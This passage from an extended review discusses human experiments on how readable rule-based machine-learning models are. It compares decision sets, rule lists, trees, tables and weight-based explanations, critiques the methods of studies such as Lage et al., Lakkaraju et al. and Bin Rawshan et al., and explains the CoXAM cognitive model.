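Lage and colleagues think the agreement between the domains suggests that general design principles may exist. However, they wrote only one set for each combination of levels and gave it the same logical structure in both domains, with drugs in place of foods. If the set with five named concepts was awkward for some other reason, it was awkward in both domains. The agreement shows that the cover story made little difference, but it is not much evidence that the same effects would appear with other rules.

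### Why did naming a concept slow people down?

Participants were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled everything out than when they used names as shorthand. Both teams had expected names to save time, because a name shortens every rule that uses it and people generally find a complicated thought easier to handle in parts.

Part of the reason is that each definition adds a line. With three named concepts, the average in these experiments, a four-line set grows to seven lines. At the 2018 rates, three extra lines would add 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference. At the 2019 rates they would add only about 3, leaving 5 to 10 seconds unexplained. A definition may well take longer than an ordinary line, though, because participants could skip lines that didn't mention their alien but had to use every definition. Lage and colleagues also suggest that people would rather work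 out the answer from one long line than from two short ones.

I think the names themselves matter more. The researchers took the idea of chunks from the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in mind, but that an item can be a whole group. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA because the reader already knows those abbreviations. Participants did not already know that "windy" meant coughing or checking the news, and the ordinary meaning of the word gets in the way. The rules also stayed on the screen, so participants had little to remember. By contrast, a loan officer who sees "good credit history" in the rules every day no longer needs to look up the definition after a week.

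*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that intermediate concepts make rules easier to understand only if they mean something to the user. It also describes a study in which encouraging participants to think of meaningful names themselves did not help. Large language models may now make good names easier to supply. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), they can propose names and definitions for concepts that an algorithm finds in data, although other software still has to check that the concepts work.

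*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports a related experiment in which 99 people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of plant or fungus, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens without explanations. Some explanations merged conditions into an unnamed group, such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat. People who saw these were more accurate than people who saw the full explanation, and those whose explanations also left out irrelevant conditions were both more accurate and faster.

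The merged explanation may have helped because it revealed more of the rule, so this result doesn't clearly favour unnamed chunks. From "water or mud", readers could learn that a flower growing in mud would also qualify, whereas the full explanation mentioned only the habitat of the flower in question. The groups were also small, with 19 people seeing the full explanation and 15 to 44 seeing each of the others. Saribatur and colleagues did not test named chunks, so their experiment can't show whether a sensible name would have helped the aliens' cooks and doctors.

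### What-if questions produced more mistakes

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study, probably because participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second. When the rules got harder, they took longer and still got the answer. In pilot studies with a time limit, people guessed as time ran out, and accuracy was much lower. Lage and colleagues expect that harder rules would lead to more mistakes if people had to hurry. The two-minute limit in the experiment on hostile cases seems to have caused such mistakes.

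Even with the same instruction, accuracy varied somewhat in Narayanan and colleagues' 2018 study. In the medicine domain, it fell significantly as the decision set got longer and rose as the number of new concepts increased. The researchers wonder whether new concepts forced people to concentrate.

The type of question made a much bigger difference. What-if questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong. In the two experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were lower by a factor of about four for medicine and five and a half for recipes. At those odds, someone who gets 90% of simulation questions right would get 62% to 69% of what-if questions right, compared with 50% by guessing.

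Slack and colleagues found no such gap with decision trees, but they asked participants only for the model's new answer. The alien question was whether a meal would change from acceptable to unacceptable or the other way round. To answer it, participants had to judge the meal under both the old and the new facts, then compare the results.

Verification was also 4 to 16 seconds slower than simulation, even though it only requires a yes or no. The researchers think people worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the suggestion. Simulation also allows a shortcut. A participant who reads "spices or vegetables and grains" can choose spices and stop there, but someone verifying a meal of rice and carrots has to read to the end of the line.

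Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies could save money by using only the simulation task, because the different kinds of complexity ranked in the same order for every task. That task might be enough for comparing two versions of a rule. But it would be a bad way to find out whether applicants can work out what would change a decision about them, since people did much worse when asked to do that.

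They suggest something similar about asking people how hard a set is to use, because these ratings mostly followed the response times. But they caution that someone paid a flat $3 earns more per hour by finishing quickly, and may dislike slow questions for that reason alone.

### The people who failed the practice questions

The 2019 analysis included only participants who got all three practice questions right, or all three in a second set. Of the 900 participants, 373 did. The researchers then dropped six of them who had spent over five minutes on one question, which left 367, or 41% of the original 900.

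The two versions of the paper differ on why so many people failed the practice questions. According to the technical report, the questions filtered out people who were rushing through the study to get paid. According to the conference paper, people probably failed because the tasks were designed for experts and were hard for laypeople. If most of those who failed were rushing, the response times are those of ordinary people who are paying attention. But if most were trying, more than half of the adults who attempted to use a decision set couldn't do it reliably after a tutorial, which matters more than whether a line adds one second or three to the response time.

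The 2018 study suggests that difficulty was at least part of the problem. Its practice questions covered only verification, and 452 of the 600 participants (75%) were included in the analysis. Some of the drop to 41% could be because the later test was harder to pass by luck. Someone guessing at random would have passed the 2018 test about a third of the time. But a change in how many people were rushing seems unlikely to explain the rest.

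The exclusions also make it risky to compare these participants with those in Slack and colleagues' study, nearly all of whom stayed in the analysis. The 367 participants had some talent for this kind of logic, so the effects in the table may be larger for other people.

The invented domain also limits the results. Because each alien came with its own rules, participants were always reading a set for the first time. A loan officer who applies the same set all day soon knows where to look, so an extra line may slow the officer down very little. Participants also had no way to notice a bad rule, because they had no outside knowledge of which spices an alien should have. A doctor, by contrast, may object to a rule that assigns asthma patients a lower risk. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that later work has to connect these tasks to finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model.

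### What should a learning algorithm penalise?

Algorithms that learn decision sets usually give up some accuracy to keep the rules simple. Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm, for example, penalises the number of rules, their length, and the overlap between them. Lage and colleagues advise designers to worry less about overlap and more about length and introducing new concepts.

The advice about length is reasonable for the number of rules, but there is less evidence for limiting the number of conditions in each rule, as many algorithms do. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) defines complexity as the total number of conditions across all rules, and caps it. By this measure, the lender's three rules have a complexity of six. The alien experiments lengthened the outputs, which this measure doesn't count, and every output in the lender's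 rules is just "approve". Of the results on size, only the one about extra lines clearly applies to a set like that.

A bigger problem with the advice about overlap is that an experiment on repeated terms provides little evidence about overlap. The two are different, although Lage and colleagues treat avoiding one as equivalent to avoiding the other. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) defines the overlap between two rules as the number of cases that satisfy both. The rules "if A and B" and "if A and not B" repeat the same two terms, but no applicant can satisfy both. The rules "if A" and "if C" share no terms, but both cover anyone with sufficient income and two years in the same job.

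Overlap causes the most trouble when two rules give different answers for the same case, because the reader then needs the hidden tie-breaker. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) counts these conflicts separately, as "negative overlap". Each alien question seems to have had one deciding line, so participants never had to resolve a conflict. Models that add together contributions from several rules pose a related difficulty. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) argues that the effort of tracing a prediction depends on how many rules apply at once, and that no single rule can be read as the model's conclusion when some of them push in opposite directions. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from counting rules in fitted models, not from timing readers. I would keep penalising overlap between conflicting rules until someone has timed readers using these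 models.

*A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* (Sabbatini, July 2026) proposes replacing the separate penalties with one formula. It multiplies the number of rules by the average complexity score of a rule, and by a further factor if the rules have an order. In the simplest version, each of the lender's conditions scores 2, so each rule scores 4 and the set scores 12. Adjustable exponents allow for users who mind some kinds of complexity more than others. Sabbatini acknowledges that the formula ignores overlap and the complexity of the outputs. He tried it on six sets of rules for classifying iris flowers and five invented user profiles, but not on people.

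The 2019 results don't fit Sabbatini's formula well. By that formula, 10 similar lines take five times as much effort as 2. In the experiment, the extra eight lines added 8 or 9 seconds, which would be a fivefold increase only if people could answer a question about a two-line set in about 2 seconds. But Sabbatini wants to measure the effort of understanding a whole set, and a participant with one alien to feed can ignore most of the set.

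A single formula may be the wrong goal. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and co-workers had people test candidate models while the algorithm was still choosing between them, and different measures of simplicity seemed to suit different datasets. But recruiting people is expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that controlled human studies are hard to scale and that researchers have started to replace participants with language models, which can bypass the explanation they are supposed to test. Language models would be especially unhelpful for studying decision sets, where nearly all the effects were on how long a person takes to read.

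## Is the same logic easier to read as a list, a table, a tree or a picture?

The cooks and doctors in the alien experiments all read their rules as lines of plain text. The same logic can also be written as an ordered list, a table or a diagram, and readers have to work through each one differently. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets with rule lists in 2016 because they suspected that the word "else" makes rules much harder to understand.

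### What an "else" adds to the lines below it

Their paper includes a rule list for diagnosing patients, which runs roughly like this:

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or over, lung cancer.
2. Else if at risk of depression, depression.
3. Else if body mass index is above a cut-off and the patient is 60 or over, diabetes.
4. Else if headaches and dizziness, depression.
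5. Else if doctor visits are above a cut-off, diabetes.
6. Else if prone to tiredness, depression.
7. Else diabetes.

Someone tracing a single patient through the list hardly notices the "else", because they start at the top and stop at the first line that fits. By the time they reach line 6, they have already ruled out the first five.

It is much harder to say which patients the list diagnoses with depression. Lines 2, 4 and 6 all give that diagnosis, but line 6 applies to people prone to tiredness only if lines 1, 3 and 5 haven't already given them another one. To describe line 6 correctly, you have to mention smoking, age, body mass index and doctor visits, none of which appears in it.

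Incomplete information causes a similar problem. A reader who knows only that a patient is 65 and above the cut-off for body mass index might look at line 3 and conclude that the patient has diabetes. But if the patient is also a smoker with a respiratory illness, line 1 applies.

### How the algorithm chooses a decision set

In a decision set, each rule has to be accurate by itself, so the algorithm can't patch a poor rule by putting another one above it. Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm first collects the combinations of conditions that occur in at least 1% of the records. It then looks for the set of rules R with the highest total score:

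$$\max_{R}\ \lambda_1 f_1(R)+\lambda_2 f_2(R)+\dots+\lambda_7 f_7(R)$$

Each f rewards one desirable property, and each λ sets how much that property counts. The table applies the seven properties to the lender's three rules, assuming that there is one applicant of each of the eight kinds and that the lender's decisions are correct.

| What the score rewards | The lender's decision set |
|---|---|
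| Few rules | 3 rules |
| Few conditions | 6 conditions |
| Little overlap between rules with the same answer | Each of the 3 pairs of rules shares one applicant |
| Little overlap between rules with different answers | None |
| A rule for every possible answer | 1 answer of 2, since no rule leads to refusal |
| Few cases that a rule gets wrong | None |
| Many cases that some rule gets right | 4 of 8 |

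This term would reward the algorithm for adding a rule for refusals, which the lender leaves to the default. Lakkaraju and colleagues included it because rare answers can matter a lot. On their medical data, the rule list they used for comparison had no rule for two rare blood cancers.

Finding the best set of rules is computationally intractable in general. But the total score is submodular, meaning that adding a rule helps less (or hurts more) the more rules the set already contains. For such scores, a known search method guarantees an expected score of at least about two-fifths of the maximum.

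The researchers also removed terms to measure their effect on the results. On the medical data, removing the two terms for brevity raised AUC from 61.2 to 63.6, on a scale where 50 is chance, but lengthened the average rule from 3.2 conditions to 6.9. Removing the two terms for overlap hardly changed AUC, at 61.0, but raised the average overlap between rules from 9% to 16% of cases.

### 47 students describe a disease

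Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford for the user study. The students already knew how if-then-else statements work. Each student saw either the decision set or the rule list for the medical data. This rule list came from the same method as the Titanic list.

In ten true-or-false questions, students read a few facts about a patient and judged whether these were enough to be certain of a particular disease. In the other two questions, they described in plain language everyone to whom the model would give a particular diagnosis. Two people marked each description independently, and the researchers dropped the roughly one in ten on which the markers disagreed.

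| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers right | 97% | 82% |
| Seconds per true-or-false question | 28 | 36 |
| Descriptions right | 81% | 17% |
| Seconds per correct description | 113 | 397 |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The mistakes fit the explanation about "else". Students often described a rule in the list without the exceptions that earlier rules created. Whichever model they had, they usually wrote down several conditions and treated any one of them as enough for the diagnosis, which is correct for a decision set but not for a list.

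The size of the gap is less reliable than its direction. If half the students saw each model, only about eight of roughly 47 descriptions of the list were correct, so the figure of 397 seconds depends on very few answers. The algorithms also learned the set and the list separately, so the two models differed in content as well as layout, and a list with fewer exceptions would have been easier to describe.

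The marking probably favoured the decision set too. In the paper's example of a set, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness can satisfy both a rule for lung cancer and a rule for diabetes, and the hidden tie-breaker then decides the diagnosis. The marking guidelines required students who read a list to account for every exception created by an "else", but didn't mention the tie-breaker, so students who read a set could apparently ignore it.

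The paper's claim that decision sets have rules up to 63% shorter has a related weakness. When Lakkaraju and colleagues measured a line in a list, they added the conditions of all the lines above it, so the medical list averaged 8.5 conditions per rule. With 11 rules of similar length, a typical line had only one or two conditions printed on it, fewer than the set's average of 3.2. This count is a reasonable guess at the effort of describing a disease, but it overstates the effort of tracing one patient, who may match the first line.

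### Do trees avoid the problem?

A tree also has exceptions, but it shows them on the path to each answer. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) compared trees with rule lists and rule sets. The trees were post-hoc explanations of larger models, but the questions were about the trees themselves, so the results are also relevant to transparent models. The participants were 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning, and most had probably read many decision trees before, which may have made the trees easier for them to read. They were also used to programming, and the researchers formatted the rule list as program code.

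The students answered five questions about the risk of diabetes using a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list, in random order. They did better with the tree overall (p = 0.02). In one question about the list, they had to recognise that just the first three lines mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% got this right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

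These students seem to have missed that a matching line makes everything below it irrelevant, whereas the Stanford students had forgotten that earlier lines limit later ones. Both mistakes come from reading a line in a list as if it stood alone.

The students had no such difficulty with a decision set. On a second problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues compared a tree of 15 nodes with a set produced by Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm. The students were slightly more accurate with the tree, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. The results also don't allow a ranking of all three layouts, because the students never used a list for the cart or a set for diabetes. The algorithm for decision sets could not handle the hundreds of inputs in the diabetes data.

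As in the Stanford study, the models being compared did not contain the same logic. Bastani and colleagues wrote the questions without looking at the models, then adjusted the answer choices so that each version had one correct answer. For example, students had to choose which patients a hospital should help to stop smoking if it wanted to reduce diabetes, but the groups they could choose from differed between the tree and the list. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the answer choices.

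The tree also helped reveal a suspicious pattern. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it assigned a low risk to those with any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses had no known connection with diabetes, and guessed that the patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to lower their risk. The tree grouped the odd diagnoses under one branch, which made it easy to see which patients they affected. None of them appeared in the top 40 when inputs were ranked by overall influence. This is one physician's reading of one tree, but it shows how a layout can help someone find a mistake as well as follow a prediction.

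### Lining up the columns

The cleanest comparison changed only the rules' appearance. For *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) recruited 338 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific and analysed the responses of 303. Everyone read the same 18 rules, which predicted a person's risk of a disease from eight inputs, each low, medium or high.

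The inputs were originally things like age and body mass index. In a pilot study, people answered from what they already knew about diabetes and barely looked at the rules, so the researchers renamed the inputs after minerals such as calcium and magnesium.

One group saw ordinary lines of text. The other three saw a grid in which each input had its own column, so all the conditions on calcium, for example, lined up vertically. The cells contained words, small coloured graphics, or both. In the graphics, the position and colour of a filled box showed whether the value was low, medium or high.

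Participants answered two kinds of question. In one, they looked for the rules that matched a person with, say, high calcium, and gave the most common prediction among them. In the other, they looked only at rules that predicted, say, a high risk, and gave the most common value of magnesium among them. People took about 40 seconds per question with plain text, and the table shows how each grid compared.

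| Layout | Finding the prediction: time | Finding the prediction: accuracy | Finding the condition: time | Finding the condition: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with words | −18.4 s | +3 points | −7.4 s | 0 |
| Grid with graphics | −19.4 s | +2 points | −11.5 s | −2 points |
| Grid with both | −18.6 s | +2 points | −9.9 s | +1 point |

The columns nearly halved the time for the first kind of question, because people could look down one column for calcium instead of searching every line of text. The graphics saved almost no more time on those questions, but they saved about four more seconds on the second kind, where people could compare values by colour. Accuracy hardly changed, which Yuan and colleagues had predicted because they designed the questions to test speed.

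No group saw graphics without the grid, so the experiment can't show whether coloured boxes would help in ordinary lines of text. Yuan and colleagues also noted that a designer could change the order of the rules and inputs, but they showed all four groups the rules sorted by prediction and the inputs sorted by how often they appeared. People might have done worse with plain text in a random order.

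Most of these savings are larger than the time Lage and colleagues' participants saved by reading a decision set of two lines instead of ten, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Deleting rules also changes the model's predictions, while arranging them in a grid doesn't, so a designer has good reason to try the grid first.

However, the questions differ somewhat from how people ordinarily use a model. A loan officer wants the model's answer for one complete application, and finding the most common prediction among several partly matching rules doesn't provide it. Yuan and colleagues argue in the longer version of their paper, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), that people often know only some of the facts, like a physician thinking about a typical patient. Their questions suit that situation better.

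### Tables against trees

A decision table also puts each input in its own column, but exactly one row applies to each case. This is the lender's rule as a decision table, with a dash where a condition makes no difference:

| Sufficient income | No missed payments | Two years in the job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | – | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
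| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | – | refuse |

Each row is one path through the loan tree. Where paths begin the same way, the tree shows the shared part only once, but the question about the job appears in two places. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) lists such repeated branches as a weakness of trees. Its list of strengths includes the graphical layout and that readers can follow each branch independently.

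*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables with binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions can combine several inputs in a weighted sum. People answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with tables, and most found them the easiest to use. The participants were inexperienced students, according to Piltaver and colleagues, so a professional who reads trees every day might not share this preference.

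Other researchers found the opposite. *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992) tested two tools that systems analysts used to check conditional logic with the people who would rely on it. According to Yuan and colleagues, participants worked through investment strategies, and trees supported their decisions better than tables did. Trees also had a clear advantage in *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, an experiment on DEX, a program for building expert systems. Participants rated trees clearer and easier than the program's other ways of presenting logical rules, which included tables and three-dimensional graphs.

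In Allahyari and Lavesson's 2011 survey, which Piltaver and colleagues summarise, people also rated trees as more understandable than rules, but the survey measured how understandable the models seemed, not how well people used them. Piltaver and colleagues suspect that users gave some of the simple trees low ratings because the trees contradicted what the users already knew. A low rating can therefore reflect disagreement with a model's content, which a change of layout would not fix.

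Studies may disagree about tables and trees because each suits a different task. A table makes it easy to compare cases that differ in one input, while a reader can follow one case through a tree in order. Huysmans and colleagues tested this idea and found only limited support for it. They did find that checking a general statement against a model was considerably harder than classifying one case, and that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. Size could explain some of the disagreement between the studies, because a table without dashes doubles in length with every added yes-or-no input, while a tree can skip questions that no longer matter.

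The evidence that "else" causes trouble is more consistent. Students in both the Stanford study and Bastani and colleagues' experiment had trouble working out which patients a line covered or which lines mattered to a patient, even though they should have been unusually good at reading program logic. The two experiments used different lists and compared them with different alternatives. Neither shows that a list is bad for tracing one complete case from the top, which is what it suits best.

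A lender can use different layouts for different readers. Software can convert the loan list exactly into a tree for the officer who processes applications, and into a decision set for the auditor who wants to know who gets approved. A larger list could become a very long set once every "else" is written out.

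## Do people understand rules better than weights?

Lists, tables and trees are all ways of writing rules. Slack and colleagues' participants did better with trees than with weights, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues reviewed the other evidence in *Rules or Weights?* and found that some of it favored rules and some favored weights.

### Earlier results that seem to conflict

The main result in favour of rules comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a rule that explains a black box's prediction for one case, chosen so that at least 95% of similar cases that satisfy the rule get the same prediction. For example, one anchor for a model of incomes predicts at most $50,000 for anyone who has never married and has no capital gains or losses. The researchers compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which explains a single prediction with a short list of weights.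 After seeing one or two explanations, 26 students with some training in machine learning predicted the black box's answers for ten new cases, and could say "I don't know".

| Data and explanations seen | Cases answered | Right, out of those answered | Right, out of all cases | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one anchor | 43% | 100% | 43% | 13 |
| Income, one LIME | 89% | 68% | 61% | 29 |
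| Income, two anchors | 62% | 87% | 54% | 11 |
| Income, two LIME | 79% | 90% | 71% | 38 |
| Re-arrest, one anchor | 25% | 98% | 24% | 14 |
| Re-arrest, one LIME | 55% | 98% | 54% | 25 |
| Re-arrest, two anchors | 45% | 96% | 43% | 19 |
| Re-arrest, two LIME | 63% | 73% | 46% | 24 |

Ribeiro and colleagues focus on the share of answered cases that students got right, since people who are confidently wrong about a model hardly understand it. By that measure, students did much better with anchors than with LIME in two of the four comparisons, and they were faster with anchors in all four. But LIME led every time on the share of all cases answered correctly, which is the fourth column and the product of the two before it. Students who saw anchors knew when the rule didn't apply and declined to answer. Which explanation did better therefore depends on how much an unanswered case should count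 against it.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made people answer every question. They tested 32 undergraduates before and after showing them explanations. On income data, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points with LIME's weights (p = 0.014) and by a statistically insignificant 5 points with anchor rules. This is only weak evidence that weights are better, because each estimate could be off by about 9 points either way, only about four people were tested on each combination of method and data, and the researchers didn't compare the two methods directly. On what-if questions, LIME and anchors raised accuracy almost equally, by 5.3 and 5.7 points.

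One of their examples shows why an anchor may not help with a what-if question. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", which was enough to make a model classify a film review as positive. The question then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied and couldn't help people predict the new answer. A full decision tree wouldn't have this gap, because it gives an answer for every case.

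The third experiment didn't use rules. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 crowdworkers to guess whether a model would label a hotel review as fake, and then to edit the review to make the model less confident. One group practised on a logistic regression with words highlighted according to their weights. This hardly helped them guess the model's answer (54.5% correct, against 53.1% without highlighting). In the test rounds, where nobody saw highlights, their edits lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points, against 5.9 for those who had practised without highlighting. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5% level in the text, but only at the 10% level in the table.

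The effect was clearer with BERT, a neural network for language. Some participants practised with 40 influential words taken from a linear model that imitated BERT. Their later edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 points for people without explanations. People seem able to use a few strong weights to push a prediction in one direction even when they can't add up all the weights to predict the answer.

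### What students did with a tree and with weights

Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed people both rules and weights and tested them on simulation and counterfactual change. They first interviewed 24 undergraduates, who thought aloud as they worked. A neural network classified wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and the researchers renamed its answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that students would rely less on what they already knew.

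The tree and the weights both approximated the neural network that produced the answers. Students could see each approximation in full. The tree looked like an ordinary flow chart. The weights appeared in a table beside each input's value, with a bar showing whether that value was high or low. A positive total meant Type 2 and a negative total meant Type 1.

The researchers grouped what the students did into seven strategies:

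| Task | Form | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Weights | Multiply roughly, skip small contributions, and judge whether the total is positive |
| Simulation | Weights | Skip the multiplication, and go by each weight's sign and the length of the bar |
| Simulation | Tree | Trace the branches from the top |
| Counterfactual change | Weights | Calculate how far an input must move to bring the total past zero |
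| Counterfactual change | Weights | Move an influential input until the answer feels likely to flip |
| Counterfactual change | Tree | Move an input across a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path |
| Counterfactual change | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

One student had a mushroom with a total of 290, which made it Type 2. Height had a weight of 90, so the student had to reduce it by more than 290/90, or about 3.2, to bring the total below zero. The student suggested reducing it by 4, which lowers the total to −70 and makes the mushroom Type 1. An input with a weight of 10 would have had to fall by more than 29. Another student, working with a wine, needed a larger change than the limits allowed, as even the lowest allowed alcohol content didn't change the total enough.

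Another student traced a wine through the tree. Its alcohol content was 13, above the first threshold of 11. Its vinegar taint was below 0.56, and its sulphates were 0.77, above the last threshold of 0.5, so the wine was Type 2. Lowering the sulphates below 0.5 would make it Type 1.

Crossing the top threshold is a less reliable way to change the answer. If the alcohol falls to 10.9, the wine moves to the other side of the tree. As the same student remembered that side, a wine with vinegar taint below 0.33 and alcohol above 9.8 is also Type 2, so a wine with a vinegar taint of 0.3 would stay Type 2. The last threshold on a path usually works better because the neighbouring branch tends to end in the opposite answer, but the student has to trace the whole path to find it. Some students chose the top threshold anyway because they could use it for every case.

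### Rules on the screen and rules from memory

For the main study, the researchers recruited 340 people through Prolific. Another 300 failed the screening questions about the display, so the results describe people who understood it fairly quickly. Each participant worked on either wines or mushrooms and saw trees, weights, or a random mixture of the two. They did 40 simulations, learning the network's answer after each one, and then made 40 counterfactual changes without feedback. The tree or weights were visible in only half the trials.

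Someone guessing at random would get half the simulations right. The researchers chose cases in which each approximation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed the tree or the weights perfectly would score 90%.

People with trees were much less accurate when they worked from memory. On mushrooms they scored 78.7% with the tree in view and 63.9% from memory, and on wine they scored 74.8% with it in view and 63.9% from memory. People with weights did not do significantly worse when the weights were hidden. From memory, they beat people with trees on wine, by 72.3% to 63.9%. But with the explanations in view, people with trees beat people with weights on mushrooms, by 78.7% to 65.6%.

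Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalise. Another possible explanation for their results is that the weights weren't much help even when people could see them. On the mushroom task, people with visible weights scored less than two points higher than people working from a remembered tree. Everyone also learned the network's answers as they went along, so they could pick up patterns from the cases alone. No group went entirely without explanations, so we can't tell how well people would have done this way.

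The wine result is better evidence that people remember weights, but the tutorial may have contributed to it. The example for weights explained that high vinegar taint usually means Type 1, unless alcohol or sulphates are also high. The tutorial for trees had no such shortcut, and told people they didn't need to copy the tree down. It isn't clear how much of the 8-point lead came from these differences.

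*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a companion experiment with 335 people, compared a group that saw no explanations with groups that saw how much each input contributed to a prediction, either with or without its direction. After the explanations were removed, both of these groups generally did better than people who had never seen any, so some of what they learned lasted. But they may have changed their method. When people could see the contributions with their direction, a fitted model matched everyone who wasn't guessing to a strategy of adding them up. Once the contributions were hidden, it matched only 32% to 65% of people to that strategy, depending on the dataset, and the rest seemed to rely on a few inputs.

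Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees did better for mushrooms because the mushroom tree had two fewer endings than the wine tree and because the mushroom data were less linear. Nonlinearity can't be the whole explanation, since following the weights exactly would also have scored 90%. If people's mistakes in following an explanation were unrelated to whether it disagreed with the network, they gave the tree's answer in about 86% of cases and the weights' answer in only about 70%. Most of the gap would then come from people following the tree more accurately than the weights.

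The size of the model had no significant effect. The smaller trees had two levels and the larger ones three, while the weighted models had three or six weights. One extra level may be too small a change to have a detectable effect, and people who look only at the most influential inputs can ignore the extra weights.

A loan officer always has the model on the screen, so the more relevant results are those from people who could see the explanation, which favour trees in the mushroom task. A physician who uses a score at the bedside may have to remember it. The results from memory are more relevant there, and they favour weights in the wine task.

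### Did weights make it easier to change the answer?

On wine, people flipped the answer in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with trees. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that this inverse reasoning is harder than simulation. That is plausible, but the success rates on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half the simulations right and there is no such 50% baseline for choosing an input and a new value for it.

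The experiment also counted a change as successful only if it flipped the neural network's answer, so a participant could read the tree correctly, flip its answer and still fail. This was a particular risk with trees because they give exact thresholds. The instructions asked people to change the input as little as possible, so someone following them would stop just past the tree's threshold, even though the network's answer might flip somewhere else. People with trees did make smaller changes than people with weights.

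The researchers' simulations suggest that this mattered a lot. Simulated participants who saw the tree for wine and moved an input across one of its thresholds flipped the tree's answer 61% of the time, but the network's only 33% of the time. Those who calculated a change from the weights flipped the answer given by the weights 57% of the time and the network's 47% of the time. If real people behaved similarly, they were about as good at changing the tree's answer as the one given by the weights, but the tree was a worse guide to changing the network's.

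This is the main limit on applying the study to transparent models. If the lender's tree itself decides who gets a loan, an applicant who crosses the right threshold gets the loan. The wine result therefore isn't good evidence that applicants would find a published tree harder to use than published weights. The simulation results are more applicable, because the explanation and the network agreed in 90% of those cases whichever form people saw.

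### How CoXAM imitates a participant

Those simulations came from CoXAM, a program that Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote to imitate how people use rules and weights. It combines a model of memory, a model of how people settle on an answer, and a procedure for choosing a strategy.

CoXAM stores each fact about the explanation separately and gives it an activation, which determines whether the simulated person can recall it:

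$$A = \ln\left(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\right) - m + \text{noise}$$

t is the number of seconds since each earlier use of the fact, and m is the number of mismatches with what the person is trying to recall. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or −2.3. If the person also used it 25 seconds ago, its activation rises to ln(0.1 + 0.2), or −1.2. With a recall threshold of −2 and no noise, the person would remember the fact only in the second case.

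A tree requires people to remember more of these facts than a list of weights does. At each question, they have to recall the input, the threshold and where the branch leads, and at the end they have to recall the answer, so a path with three questions takes ten recalls. If each succeeded 95% of the time, a person would remember the whole path only about 60% of the time. But someone who forgets one of six weights can still add up the other five. Trees can also use the same input twice, as the wine tree does with alcohol, which makes it easy to mix up the thresholds.

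The next step turns what the person reads or remembers into an answer. CoXAM assumes that people gather evidence gradually until they have enough to decide. With weights, the strength of the evidence, E, depends on how far the contributions cancel out:

$$E = \frac{\left|\sum_i w_i x_i\right|}{\sum_i |w_i x_i|}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2aE/s^2)}$$

P is the chance of choosing the answer that the total supports, a is the person's effort, and s is the noise in their thinking. Contributions of 300 and −10 give E = 0.94, while contributions of 300 and −250 give E = 0.09. If 2a/s² is 3, the person chooses the supported answer 94% of the time in the first case but only 57% in the second. The person also takes longer to decide when the evidence is weak. This fits one student's interview comment that totals close to zero were hard to judge.

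For a tree, CoXAM adds up the distances between the inputs and the thresholds on the path. That seems less realistic, because a wine far above one threshold but barely above the next would count as easy, even though a mistake at the second threshold could change the answer.

Finally, CoXAM chooses the strategy with the highest value:

$$V = \text{chance of success} - \gamma \times \text{expected seconds}$$

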